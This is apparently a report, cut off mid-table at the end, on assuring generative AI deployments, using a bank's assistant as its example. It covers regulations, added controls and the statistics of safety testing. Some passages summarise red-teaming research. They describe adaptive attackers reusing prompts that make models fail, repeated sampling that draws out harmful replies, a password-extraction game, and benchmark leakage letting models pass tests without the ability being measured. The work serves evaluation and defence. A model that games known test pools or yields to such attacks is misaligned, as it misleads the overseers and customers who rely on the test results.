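# Assurance for generative AI deployments: evaluation, data provenance and behaviour monitoring for text, image, audio and code models

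## What assurance means, and how generative models differ from predictive ones

Assurance means gathering and judging evidence to justify confidence in a claim about a system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how producers in healthcare, nuclear power and car-making write up such evidence to show regulators that a system meets certification standards. Banks and other large organisations also have routines for assuring predictive models, which return a score, a class or a forecast from a fixed set of possible answers. Generative models instead produce new text, images, audio or code. Some of the routines for predictive models work unchanged on generative ones, others work only after someone has decided what counts as a right answer, and a few do not work at all.

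### Claim, argument and evidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines assurance in its glossary as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. NIST adapted this wording from an international standard. The standard's essential idea, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1:2019* (2019), is a claim supported by argument and evidence.

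A claim in this sense must be able to turn out false. NIST's strict definition, taken from the same standard, is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the values of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about them, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The model is accurate" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify at what, how often or for whom the model is accurate.

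Suppose a bank uses a predictive model that takes in a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. The bank would like to claim that no more than 2% of next year's borrowers in the lowest-risk band will default within twelve months. Its evidence is a set of old loans that the model's builders kept out of training. Of these, 4,000 fall in the lowest-risk band, and 60 of those (1.5%) defaulted. The argument connecting that figure to the claim is roughly that luck is an unlikely explanation for a result this far under 2% across 4,000 loans, that "default" means the same thing in the old records as in the claim, and that next year's borrowers will resemble the old ones, so the old rate is a fair guide to the new one.

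The argument is easy to overlook because the evidence looks strong. If the bank starts lending to students in the spring, the 1.5% is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

Engineers call the written version an assurance case. The scope of the relevant part of BSI's standard *Systems and software engineering* lists its components as a top-level claim, an argument through several layers of smaller claims, the evidence, and the underlying assumptions. The standard requires these components to be present but doesn't set requirements for their quality, so a complete assurance case can still be weak.

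Claims also differ in how hard they are to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes, among other types, direct assertions of safety, claims that hold only within stated constraints, and claims that rest on limits to what a system can do, such as restricted access to tools. Limits on access are often the easiest to demonstrate. For example, a bank that wants to claim that a new system will never change a customer's interest rate could test it on thousands of requests, or it could block the system's access to the database that holds the rates and keep a copy of the access settings as evidence.

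### Baseline and overlay, developer and deployer

The bank now adds an assistant built on a generative model. It will write to customers, speak with them by phone, make images for leaflets and draft code for the bank's staff.

Much of the protection an assistant needs already exists. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure and leaves evidence that someone carried it out. An example is a rule that two people must approve any change to a live system, with both names kept on file. Organisations usually start from a baseline, the set of controls that applies to every system of a given importance, and adjust it for each system. Ross and Pillitteri set out three security baselines for the US federal government, covering low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems, and a privacy baseline that applies at every level. An assistant has servers and user accounts like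 any other system, so NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* treats the ordinary control catalogue as a common foundation for managing risk to AI.

An overlay is a published set of additions and changes to a baseline for one kind of technology. By NIST's definition, it may be stricter or looser than the baseline. One example is NIST's (2026) draft outline for predictive AI, part of a planned series with a separate volume for generative models. The drafters assume that the moderate baseline is in place, which already includes least privilege, the rule that everyone gets only the access they need. The overlay keeps this rule and adds guidance on applying it to models and data pipelines as well as to people.

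Responsibility for this work is split between the developer, which trains the model (EU law says "provider"), and the deployer, which puts it to use. Here the bank is the deployer, and it bought the model from someone else. A sensible division makes the developer responsible for the training data, permission to use that data, general tests, and telling customers when a new version replaces the old one. The bank is responsible for how it uses the model, which includes choosing the assistant's tasks and the data it can reach, testing it in that setting, keeping records and correcting mistakes.

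The deployer's duties often depend on the developer's evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the other US bank regulators in April 2026, describes validating bought-in models as an important part of model risk management, but acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the underlying code, data or method. For generative models, much of this evidence is missing. When the US Government Accountability Office interviewed commercial developers for *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), they disclosed little about their training data beyond high-level descriptions. Outside firms can supply some of the missing evidence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, names developers, deployers and third parties as possible providers of assurance, and gives third parties a particular role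 in independent verification.

### How the bank assures its score

The bank's routine for the loan score has four steps, and the regulators' guidance describes most of it. First, builders compute the model's error rate on loans from outside the training sample and from a later period, each labelled as repaid or defaulted. Once the score is in use, the bank compares its forecasts with what borrowers then do and watches for drift, meaning a change in customers, products or markets that makes the earlier test results unreliable. If performance strays past a set threshold, the bank recalibrates or rebuilds the model. Finally, a refused applicant can appeal by asking a member of staff to review the case.

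Three of these steps depend on outcomes that become known only later. After twelve months, the lender knows whether the borrower has defaulted. The labels are still incomplete, because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies define a model as something that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and they exclude generative AI because it is novel and rapidly evolving. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, attributed the exclusion to the pace of the technology rather than to any view that governance doesn't apply. That reading has held up fairly well. In November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative systems and at agents, which act with limited supervision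 (OCC, 2026). The OCC now writes "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. Examiners are to use the framework to supplement existing practice, without treating AI as a separate category of risk, and it sets no enforceable requirements.

### What each step becomes for a letter, a voice, a picture or a program

When a customer asks the bank's assistant whether she can skip July's payment, there are thousands of good replies, so a test set built from old cases can't supply a single correct one. Somebody has to write down what a good reply needs: the right amount and date, no promise that the bank's rules forbid, and a tone suited to a person short of money. A person or another model then has to read and judge each reply. Two readers will agree about the amount but may well disagree about the tone.

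Transcripts miss some faults in telephone calls. The assistant may talk over a caller who pauses, or say something correct too fast for the caller to follow. A leaflet picture can match its brief and still contain another firm's logo. Some faults are visible only across a set of pictures. If sixty leaflets show only young borrowers, each leaflet still looks fine on its own. Code is the easiest output to check, because staff can run a program against tests and see whether it passes. But a program that passes every test of normal use can still have a flaw that lets an intruder in.

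An error rate is also much less useful for the assistant than for the score. The score can lead to two kinds of mistake, lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have paid, and the bank can estimate the cost of each. The assistant's mistakes range from a stray comma to a false promise of debt relief, and a single percentage would lump them together. The assistant may also answer the same request differently each time, so a tester who asks once will usually miss a fault that appears in one reply out of two hundred. Capgemini's *Model Risk Management* (2025) points out that this variability complicates validation methods built around consistent results.

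Checking for drift is harder with generative models because there is usually no later outcome to compare the output with. A bank won't learn from later events that a letter was misleading unless the customer complains. The developer may also update the model when the bank has changed nothing, and users may try to defeat the safeguards, which according to GAO can take no more than skill in wording a prompt. So the bank has to examine the content itself. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the examiners' framework, includes monitoring for rare events that could cause material harm as well as for average performance. It also lists prompts, outputs and logs among the new data that a bank may need to govern. The bank needs these records for monitoring, but they contain customers' private information.

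People can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal against. A refused loan applicant knows this, but a customer who receives a fluent letter may not realise it is wrong, and a security hole in a program isn't addressed to anyone who could appeal. Generated output is also harder to correct completely. The bank can reverse a loan decision, but it can't recall a leaflet picture that people have copied and passed on.

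Human review is more useful for some of the four kinds of output than for others. Morrison Foerster distinguishes between a person who approves each output before use and a person who watches and can step in. Staff can approve letters, leaflets and code in advance if the volume is small enough, but the bank can only have someone monitor a live telephone call and step in, because staff can't approve each sentence before it is spoken.

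### Differences of kind and differences of degree

Generative models differ from predictive ones only in degree in having many acceptable answers, no single correct label and varying output. Recommender systems, which NIST counts as predictive AI alongside credit underwriting, share all three features. A film service that picks ten titles for a viewer has many acceptable lists to choose from. It also has no single correct label, because a click shows that the viewer took something on offer but gives no information about the films that never appeared. Some services vary their lists on purpose to learn what people like. These differences between generative and predictive models are large when the output is a letter and smaller when it is code that comes with tests.

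Sending outputs outside the organisation is also a difference of degree. Banks sent out letters long before they had language models, but those letters came from templates with an author and an approver, and a letter written by an AI assistant may have neither.

The differences of kind arise because a predictive model has a fixed set of possible answers. The bank can describe every output its loan score could give, because each is a number between 0 and 1. A number can be wrong, and decisions based on it can be unlawfully discriminatory, but it can't itself be a libel, an explicit picture of a real person or directions for making a weapon. A recommender can promote such material, but somebody else made it. The service can also screen its catalogue beforehand, whereas nobody can screen every letter an assistant might write.

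Generative models can also reproduce their training data in ordinary use, such as a page of someone's novel or a stranger's address, because their outputs are the same sort of thing as that data. Predictive models can't do this, although an attacker who queries a score many times may be able to infer that a certain person's record was in the training data.

GAO distinguishes generative AI by the novel content it produces, the volume of its training data, and the size and complexity of its models. Only the first is a difference of kind. But the volume of data matters in practice, because a bank can account for its own loan records more easily than anyone can account for a collection of up to trillions of data points, much of it from the public web.

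OCC ties the strictness of controls to the consequences of failure. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By that standard, the bank should worry more about the telephone than about a first draft of code that a programmer will read, though the code becomes a greater concern if nobody will read it.

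### The four added controls

The bank needs to add four controls to its baseline, or expand them well beyond what it did for the score. Pre-release evaluation takes the place of the labelled test set. Benchmark integrity matters because the bank will choose a model partly on its benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GAO notes that test items can leak into training data. A model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability being tested. Training-data authorisation was barely an issue when the bank used its own loan records, but it is now, because material that anyone can read online may still be under copyright. Logging and monitoring replace the outcomes that the bank no longer receives automatically, and marks on outputs may help once content has left the bank.

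| Added control | Claim it supports | Evidence it leaves | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | In the bank's own setting, the assistant's letters, calls, pictures and programs fail no more often than an agreed rate, with a stricter limit for severe failures | Test cases, marking rules, outputs and scores; the decision to release, change or stop | Deployer, plus the developer's general tests |
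| Benchmark integrity | A published score reflects the ability or behaviour that the benchmark's makers set out to measure | Searches for leaked test items, corrections to answer keys, results on fresh tasks | Developer and outside testers |
| Training-data authorisation | The developer had permission or another legal ground for using each part of the training data | Lists of sources, licences, records of objections and removals | Developer |
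| Logging and monitoring | The assistant behaves in use as it did in testing, and the bank will notice if that changes | Inputs, outputs and actions with the model version; alerts, complaints and incident reports | Deployer |

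## What published rules and standards require

Governments and standards bodies have published long lists of controls for generative AI, and most of the bank's four added controls appear in at least one of them. These lists are evidence of what experts and lawmakers agree an organisation should do, but they don't show that the controls work. For example, every bank in the country could comply with a standard that requires putting 1,000 test questions to its assistant, without anyone finding out whether the assistants that passed then misled fewer customers.

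Rules can still help the bank. They can require a developer to document information that the bank has no other way to learn, and the bank can check its own plans against the rules.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

The broadest American list is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It accompanies a January 2023 framework that covers all kinds of AI. Both are voluntary.

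The profile names twelve risks that generative models create or worsen. Five arise mainly when the model malfunctions. It may state falsehoods confidently (NIST calls this "confabulation"), produce hateful or dangerous content, leak or correctly guess private facts, treat groups of people unequally, or carry hidden faults from other firms' data and components. Another five arise mainly from how people use the model. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sexual images of children or non-consenting adults, disinformation, cyberattacks, and users who trust the system too much or become attached to it. The remaining two are environmental damage and the copying of protected works or trade secrets.

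These risks apply more to some kinds of output than others. NIST treats confabulation as mostly a problem for text, since someone who asks for a picture or a song may well want something that never existed. The bank's telephone calls are an exception, because a wrong repayment figure is as much an error in speech as in text.

The profile mainly covers four areas, which are governance, content provenance (information that shows where an output came from), testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. Only testing before release exactly matches one of the bank's added controls. The profile covers permission to use training data in less depth. One suggested action is to set policies for "documenting the origin and history of training data", but this documentation doesn't establish permission, since even a complete history might show that the developer copied a novel without asking.

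One suggested action is to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them before approving a release. Another is to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. A third, especially important for a buyer like the bank, is to write contracts that let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes.

NIST doesn't supply thresholds, so a bank could set its own at one false promise in 10,000 letters or at one in 50. NIST had some reason to hold back, since it describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. It has since covered benchmarks in AI 800-2 and monitoring after release in AI 800-4.

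### NIST's overlays

NIST is also writing AI overlays for its catalogue of security and privacy controls, and these should be more exact. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), lists five use cases: adapting and using a generative assistant, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. NIST added "Super Intelligence" to the project's name in October 2026, under the same executive order that the OCC followed.

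NIST assumes that the moderate baseline is already in place, but it has asked for comments on this assumption and may revise it. The generative and predictive overlays will have different controls. The bank has both kinds of system, so it would use the two overlays together.

The predictive overlay exists only as an annotated outline, dated January 2026. The generative overlay is still only a planned volume and a described use case. NIST first planned to publish a draft of one overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. The project page, updated on October 20, 2026, has a concept paper and the predictive outline but no full draft of any overlay. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

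The outline's summary table shows how the overlay would change eleven sample controls. It separates changes to the requirement, to a value that each organisation fills in, and to the explanatory discussion. All eleven controls get new discussion, but only the vulnerability-scanning control also gets a new value, and none gets a new requirement. NIST chose these controls as illustrations, so the finished overlay may go further. NIST has also invited suggestions for controls that the catalogue lacks.

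The overlays are also meant only to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The bank could apply an overlay correctly and the assistant could still write letters offering payment holidays that the bank doesn't allow, because such letters involve no data theft or break-in.

### A management standard, a checklist and a test guide

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI of any kind. The organisation must adopt a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation records which ones it applies and why it left out the others. An outside auditor can then certify the management system. The certificate is evidence that the system exists and that people use it, but it is little evidence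 of the quality of the AI's output. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two certified organisations may accept very different rates.

In July 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its AI Controls Matrix, which extends its existing checklist for cloud services. The matrix has 243 control objectives under 18 headings, 17 from the cloud checklist and a new one on model security. It also assigns controls to the parties in the supply chain, such as the cloud host, the model's developer and the firm that builds the application. This would help the bank find controls that it and its supplier each assumed the other was handling.

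Singapore's guidance is closer to instructions for testers. In May 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority released a draft "Starter Kit" for comment, covering applications built on language models and not just the models. The draft dealt with four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and prompts written to defeat the safeguards. Testing the whole application suits the bank, whose assistant combines a bought-in model with the bank's own instructions and records. The bank would still have to choose its own pass marks, and would need other tests for its leaflet pictures and telephone voice.

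### China's numerical limits

China's standard for generative AI services is the only one in this section that sets pass marks. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and covers services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public. About forty organisations drafted it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

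It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion of the state to obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with higher safety requirements, including medical and financial ones.

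Some of the numbers below are requirements in the body of the standard, and the others come from an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference".

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before collection and again afterwards | Random sample, size not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Requirement |
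| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each modality | 96% acceptable | Reference method |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data for each modality | 98% acceptable | Reference method |
| Model outputs | 1,000 questions with people judging and 1,000 with software judging, from a pool of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks | Pass mark is a requirement; sample sizes are a reference method |
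| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a pool of at least 500 | At least 95% refused | Reference method |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a pool of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused | Reference method |

A 90% pass mark allows one test output in ten to fail, but customers asking ordinary questions of a filtered service should see far fewer failures. The test questions are meant to provoke bad outputs, and the assessor counts what the model produces before any separate filter acts.

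The averaging is a bigger problem because it can hide a model's failure in an entire category. The reference method sets a minimum of 20 questions for each of the commercial and personal harms. If a pool of 2,000 has 20 questions on privacy, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that fails all ten loses one percentage point and can still pass comfortably. To assess privacy, an assessor has to look at the results for that category separately.

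The pair of refusal tests is better designed, because a model that passed the first by refusing everything would fail the second. The second test's questions, which the model should answer, cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A cautious developer might otherwise block these subjects altogether.

The standard also goes further than NIST's profile on permission to use training data. A company that trains on an open dataset must comply with its licence or obtain authorisation. It needs collection records for data it gathers itself, and it may not take pages whose owners have barred automated collection. When it buys data, it needs a valid contract and supporting documents from the seller. Users must have a convenient way to stop the company training on what they type, such as an option no more than four clicks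 from the main screen.

*GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) has less legal force than its precise requirements suggest, since a commercial catalogue lists it as a "recommended" national standard. According to its introduction, though, it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that needs to register has good reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, was unsure in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) how far Chinese companies would follow such rules while rushing to develop new models.

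### The EU's duties and dates

The EU AI Act is binding law. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and include the large language models behind most assistants.

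The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, including by red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act doesn't set a pass mark for these evaluations.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

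The EU amended the Act that summer, on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees those models. The main delay was for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Duties for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

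If the bank also lent to people in the EU, its older model, the loan score, would face the heavier duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the deferred high-risk uses. An assistant that only answers questions about payments would mostly face transparency duties, such as telling callers that they are talking to a machine. The amendments didn't postpone that duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Under the amendments, however, generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as synthetic.

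### US bank supervision

American banks have less guidance on generative AI. The joint guidance of April 2026 excludes it, though the agencies planned to ask the public for information about how banks use it. Even for the models the guidance covers, a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it, according to the OCC's April bulletin. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced 2011 guidance that many in the industry had found too prescriptive yet unclear in places, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

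The OCC's framework for examiners, published in November, fills part of the gap. Its sixteen components include testing, data governance, privacy and vendor risk, and it adds a sample method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Much of it describes what a bank "may" do. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document before deployment what a system is for, what it isn't for, which data it can access and when a person must review its work. Documenting all this for its assistant would give a bank a good start on an assurance case, but the framework doesn't provide any error rates to include.

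The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Control | Threshold | Legal force |
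|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Generative AI Profile | Suggested actions on governance, provenance, testing and incidents | Each organisation sets its own | Voluntary |
| NIST, AI overlays | Security controls on top of the moderate baseline | None set for generative AI | Guidance in preparation; no full draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policy, risk and impact assessment, internal audit | None for outputs | Voluntary, with outside certification |
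| AI Controls Matrix | 243 control objectives under 18 headings | None for outputs | Voluntary |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Tests of language-model applications for four risks | Each organisation sets its own | Voluntary |
| Standardization Administration of China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Sampling of data and outputs, refusal tests, permission for training data | 5% limit per data source; 90% pass rate for outputs; others for reference | Recommended standard that supports registration |
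| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; evaluation and incident reports for the largest models | 10^25 operations triggers the extra duties | Binding, with fines |
| OCC and other agencies, April 2026 guidance | Validation and monitoring of predictive models | None | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI |
| OCC, November 2026 framework | Sixteen components for examiners to consider | None | Not enforceable |

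### One baseline for everything, or special rules?

Whether generative AI needs its own rules is still disputed. The question matters to the bank because, if every new technology gets its own rulebook, staff will spend much of their time recording the same control twice.

The first argument for a technology-neutral baseline is that the bank already controls who can enter its systems, which suppliers it uses and how it handles complaints. NIST's outline supports this, because none of its eleven sample controls needed a new requirement. So does the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, which has seventeen headings carried over from cloud services. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argued that examiners already have tools they can use on these systems.

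But the controls that carry over so easily mostly concern security and management. Nothing in NIST's sample would let the bank check whether a letter is true. A loan-scoring model never has to refuse a question, so rules written for loan scoring don't need a refusal test. The US agencies also define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which would fit a letter badly even without the explicit exclusion.

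The second argument for neutral rules is that they go out of date more slowly. NIST based its 2024 profile partly on studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had put extra safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give serious help with such an attack. A duty not to mislead customers does not need revising when such evidence changes, and it applied to the bank's telephone assistant from its first day in use.

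This argument is right about detailed lists of risks, but general rules often last because they leave the difficult decisions to the reader. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that the April guidance left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. If one bank checked its assistant by reading 50 letters and another by reading 50,000, both could claim to have met a general duty to validate.

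Supporters of specific rules can point out that numerical requirements are easier to check. An examiner can repeat China's refusal test and find that a company failed it, which is hard to do with a promise of "appropriate testing". Specific rules can also produce evidence that a deployer has no power to demand. The bank can't make its supplier explain where the training data came from, but the EU can require at least a summary.

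However, a company that knows the test can train its model to pass it. China's standard suggests building a pool of risky questions, using them to improve the model, and then testing the model again. If the company draws its training questions and its final test from the same pool, a high pass rate may show only that the model has learned those questions. Fixed numbers can also become outdated. A threshold of 10^25 operations will miss a dangerous model if developers find a way to train it with fewer.

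On balance, the case for neutral rules is stronger for security, supplier management and record-keeping, where the bank mostly needs an explanation of how a familiar control applies to a model. The case for specific rules is stronger for testing open-ended output and for permission to use training data, because the bank's old baseline covers little of either. These specific rules will need frequent revision. The Chinese drafters partly allowed for this by putting the 5% and 90% limits among the requirements but most of the sample sizes in the reference appendix, which calls for new test questions at least once a month.

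## The statistics of testing open-ended output

Nobody can list all the letters a bank's AI assistant could write, so any test of the assistant is a sample. How much a sample shows depends on how many letters the bank reads and how it picks them, and hardly at all on how many other letters are possible. But the worst failures are rare, and it takes a very large sample to learn much about a rare event. A bank that reads 50 letters and finds no false promises therefore has only limited evidence that the assistant rarely makes them.

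### No failures in n tests

Suppose the assistant fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the bank tests n conversations picked at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If all of them do pass, the bank wants to know how large p could be before such a clean result becomes implausible. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the limit is the p that solves

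(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, cites Clopper and Pearson's work of 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand's of 1983 for bounds of this kind.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the bank can't tell from these tests.

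| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures a day this allows at a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row roughly describes an assessor who follows China's reference method and draws about ten questions on privacy. A model that passes all ten could still fail in a quarter of cases.

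The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find no failures. Smaller tests are much easier to pass by luck. Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of answering 520 prompts without a failure. But Kaur argues against dismissing failure-free results, since 299 of them are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which may be all the bank needs for common faults.

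A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the bank fixes that failure and runs the same 3,000 tests again, a clean result shows only that the fix worked on a test the bank already knew about. The bank needs fresh conversations before it can use the rule again.

### Independence, resemblance and people who are trying

The derivation multiplied n probabilities, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Test writers often start from a few templates and reword them. If 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 wordings each, a model that handles one wording of a template will tend to handle the other 24. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 tests carry about as much information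 as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly where it matters.

Published results often leave out what a reader would need to make such a correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, even though users receive individual responses. Results of zero can omit even more. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results from several developers and found that "n" counted repeated runs of one task in one document and tasks with up to 30 attempts each in another. A "0%" with no denominator might even be a small positive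 rate rounded down.

The rule also assumes that the bank draws its tests from the same mix of conversations that its customers will bring. This assumption matters more than independence, and no number of extra tests can replace it. If every failure comes from questions about a payment scheme that the bank launches in July, a test with no failures in May puts no limit on the failure rate in August. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send.

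Attackers deliberately break both assumptions. They look for conversations that make the model fail and reuse them, so a failure that random sampling would hit once in a million tries can occur every time an attacker sends a message. They can also repeat the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When asked once and using its most likely wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

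Hiring an expert attacker helps, but the number of messages the expert sends is not the sample size. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one person as a single trial if the person adjusts each one based on the previous reply.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Direct testing for one-in-a-million failures takes about three million clean conversations, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. A query that produced a safe reply may still have come close to producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability that each query draws out the bad behaviour, rather than recording pass or fail. They then rank the queries by that probability and study how quickly it rises towards the top of the list.

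Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth worst produces the failure once in a million (10⁶) replies and the worst once in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold step up the ranking. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have an exponent of about 2.7, or one failure in roughly 460 replies, and the worst of 100,000 will fail about once in 60. The actual method converts each failure probability p into a score, −log(−log p), plots it against the logarithm of the query's rank, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and storms, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to fall on a straight line.

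To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against larger ones. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation for anyone with access to the model's word probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

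Those are good results for an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude, but the test conditions favoured the method. The small and large sets came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasting method on real user prompts to a chatbot that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast replies that begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

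Schwarzer and Niekum trace errors of this kind to two assumptions: that the line stays straight beyond the data, when it may bend upwards, and that the sample contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. In a game they built, where users try to extract a password, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one, and the ordinary prompts gave no sign of the rare ones. Their remedy is to retrain the model until its failures follow the line. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings, but a bank with a bought-in model can't do it.

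A high forecast is therefore a good reason to delay a release, and a low one is weak reassurance.

Other methods estimate small probabilities without extrapolating. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample replies from it, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks the rare event into stages, each about a tenth as likely as the one before, so four stages reach a probability of one in 10,000. Its experiments cover overlong and endlessly repetitive replies, which are easier to recognise than a misleading letter.

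### When the judge makes mistakes

Reading 50,000 letters is expensive, so the bank will probably use an automated judge, a model that scores another model's outputs. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, and an assistant that fails in 0.1% of a million outputs:

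| | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Good outputs | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| All outputs | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

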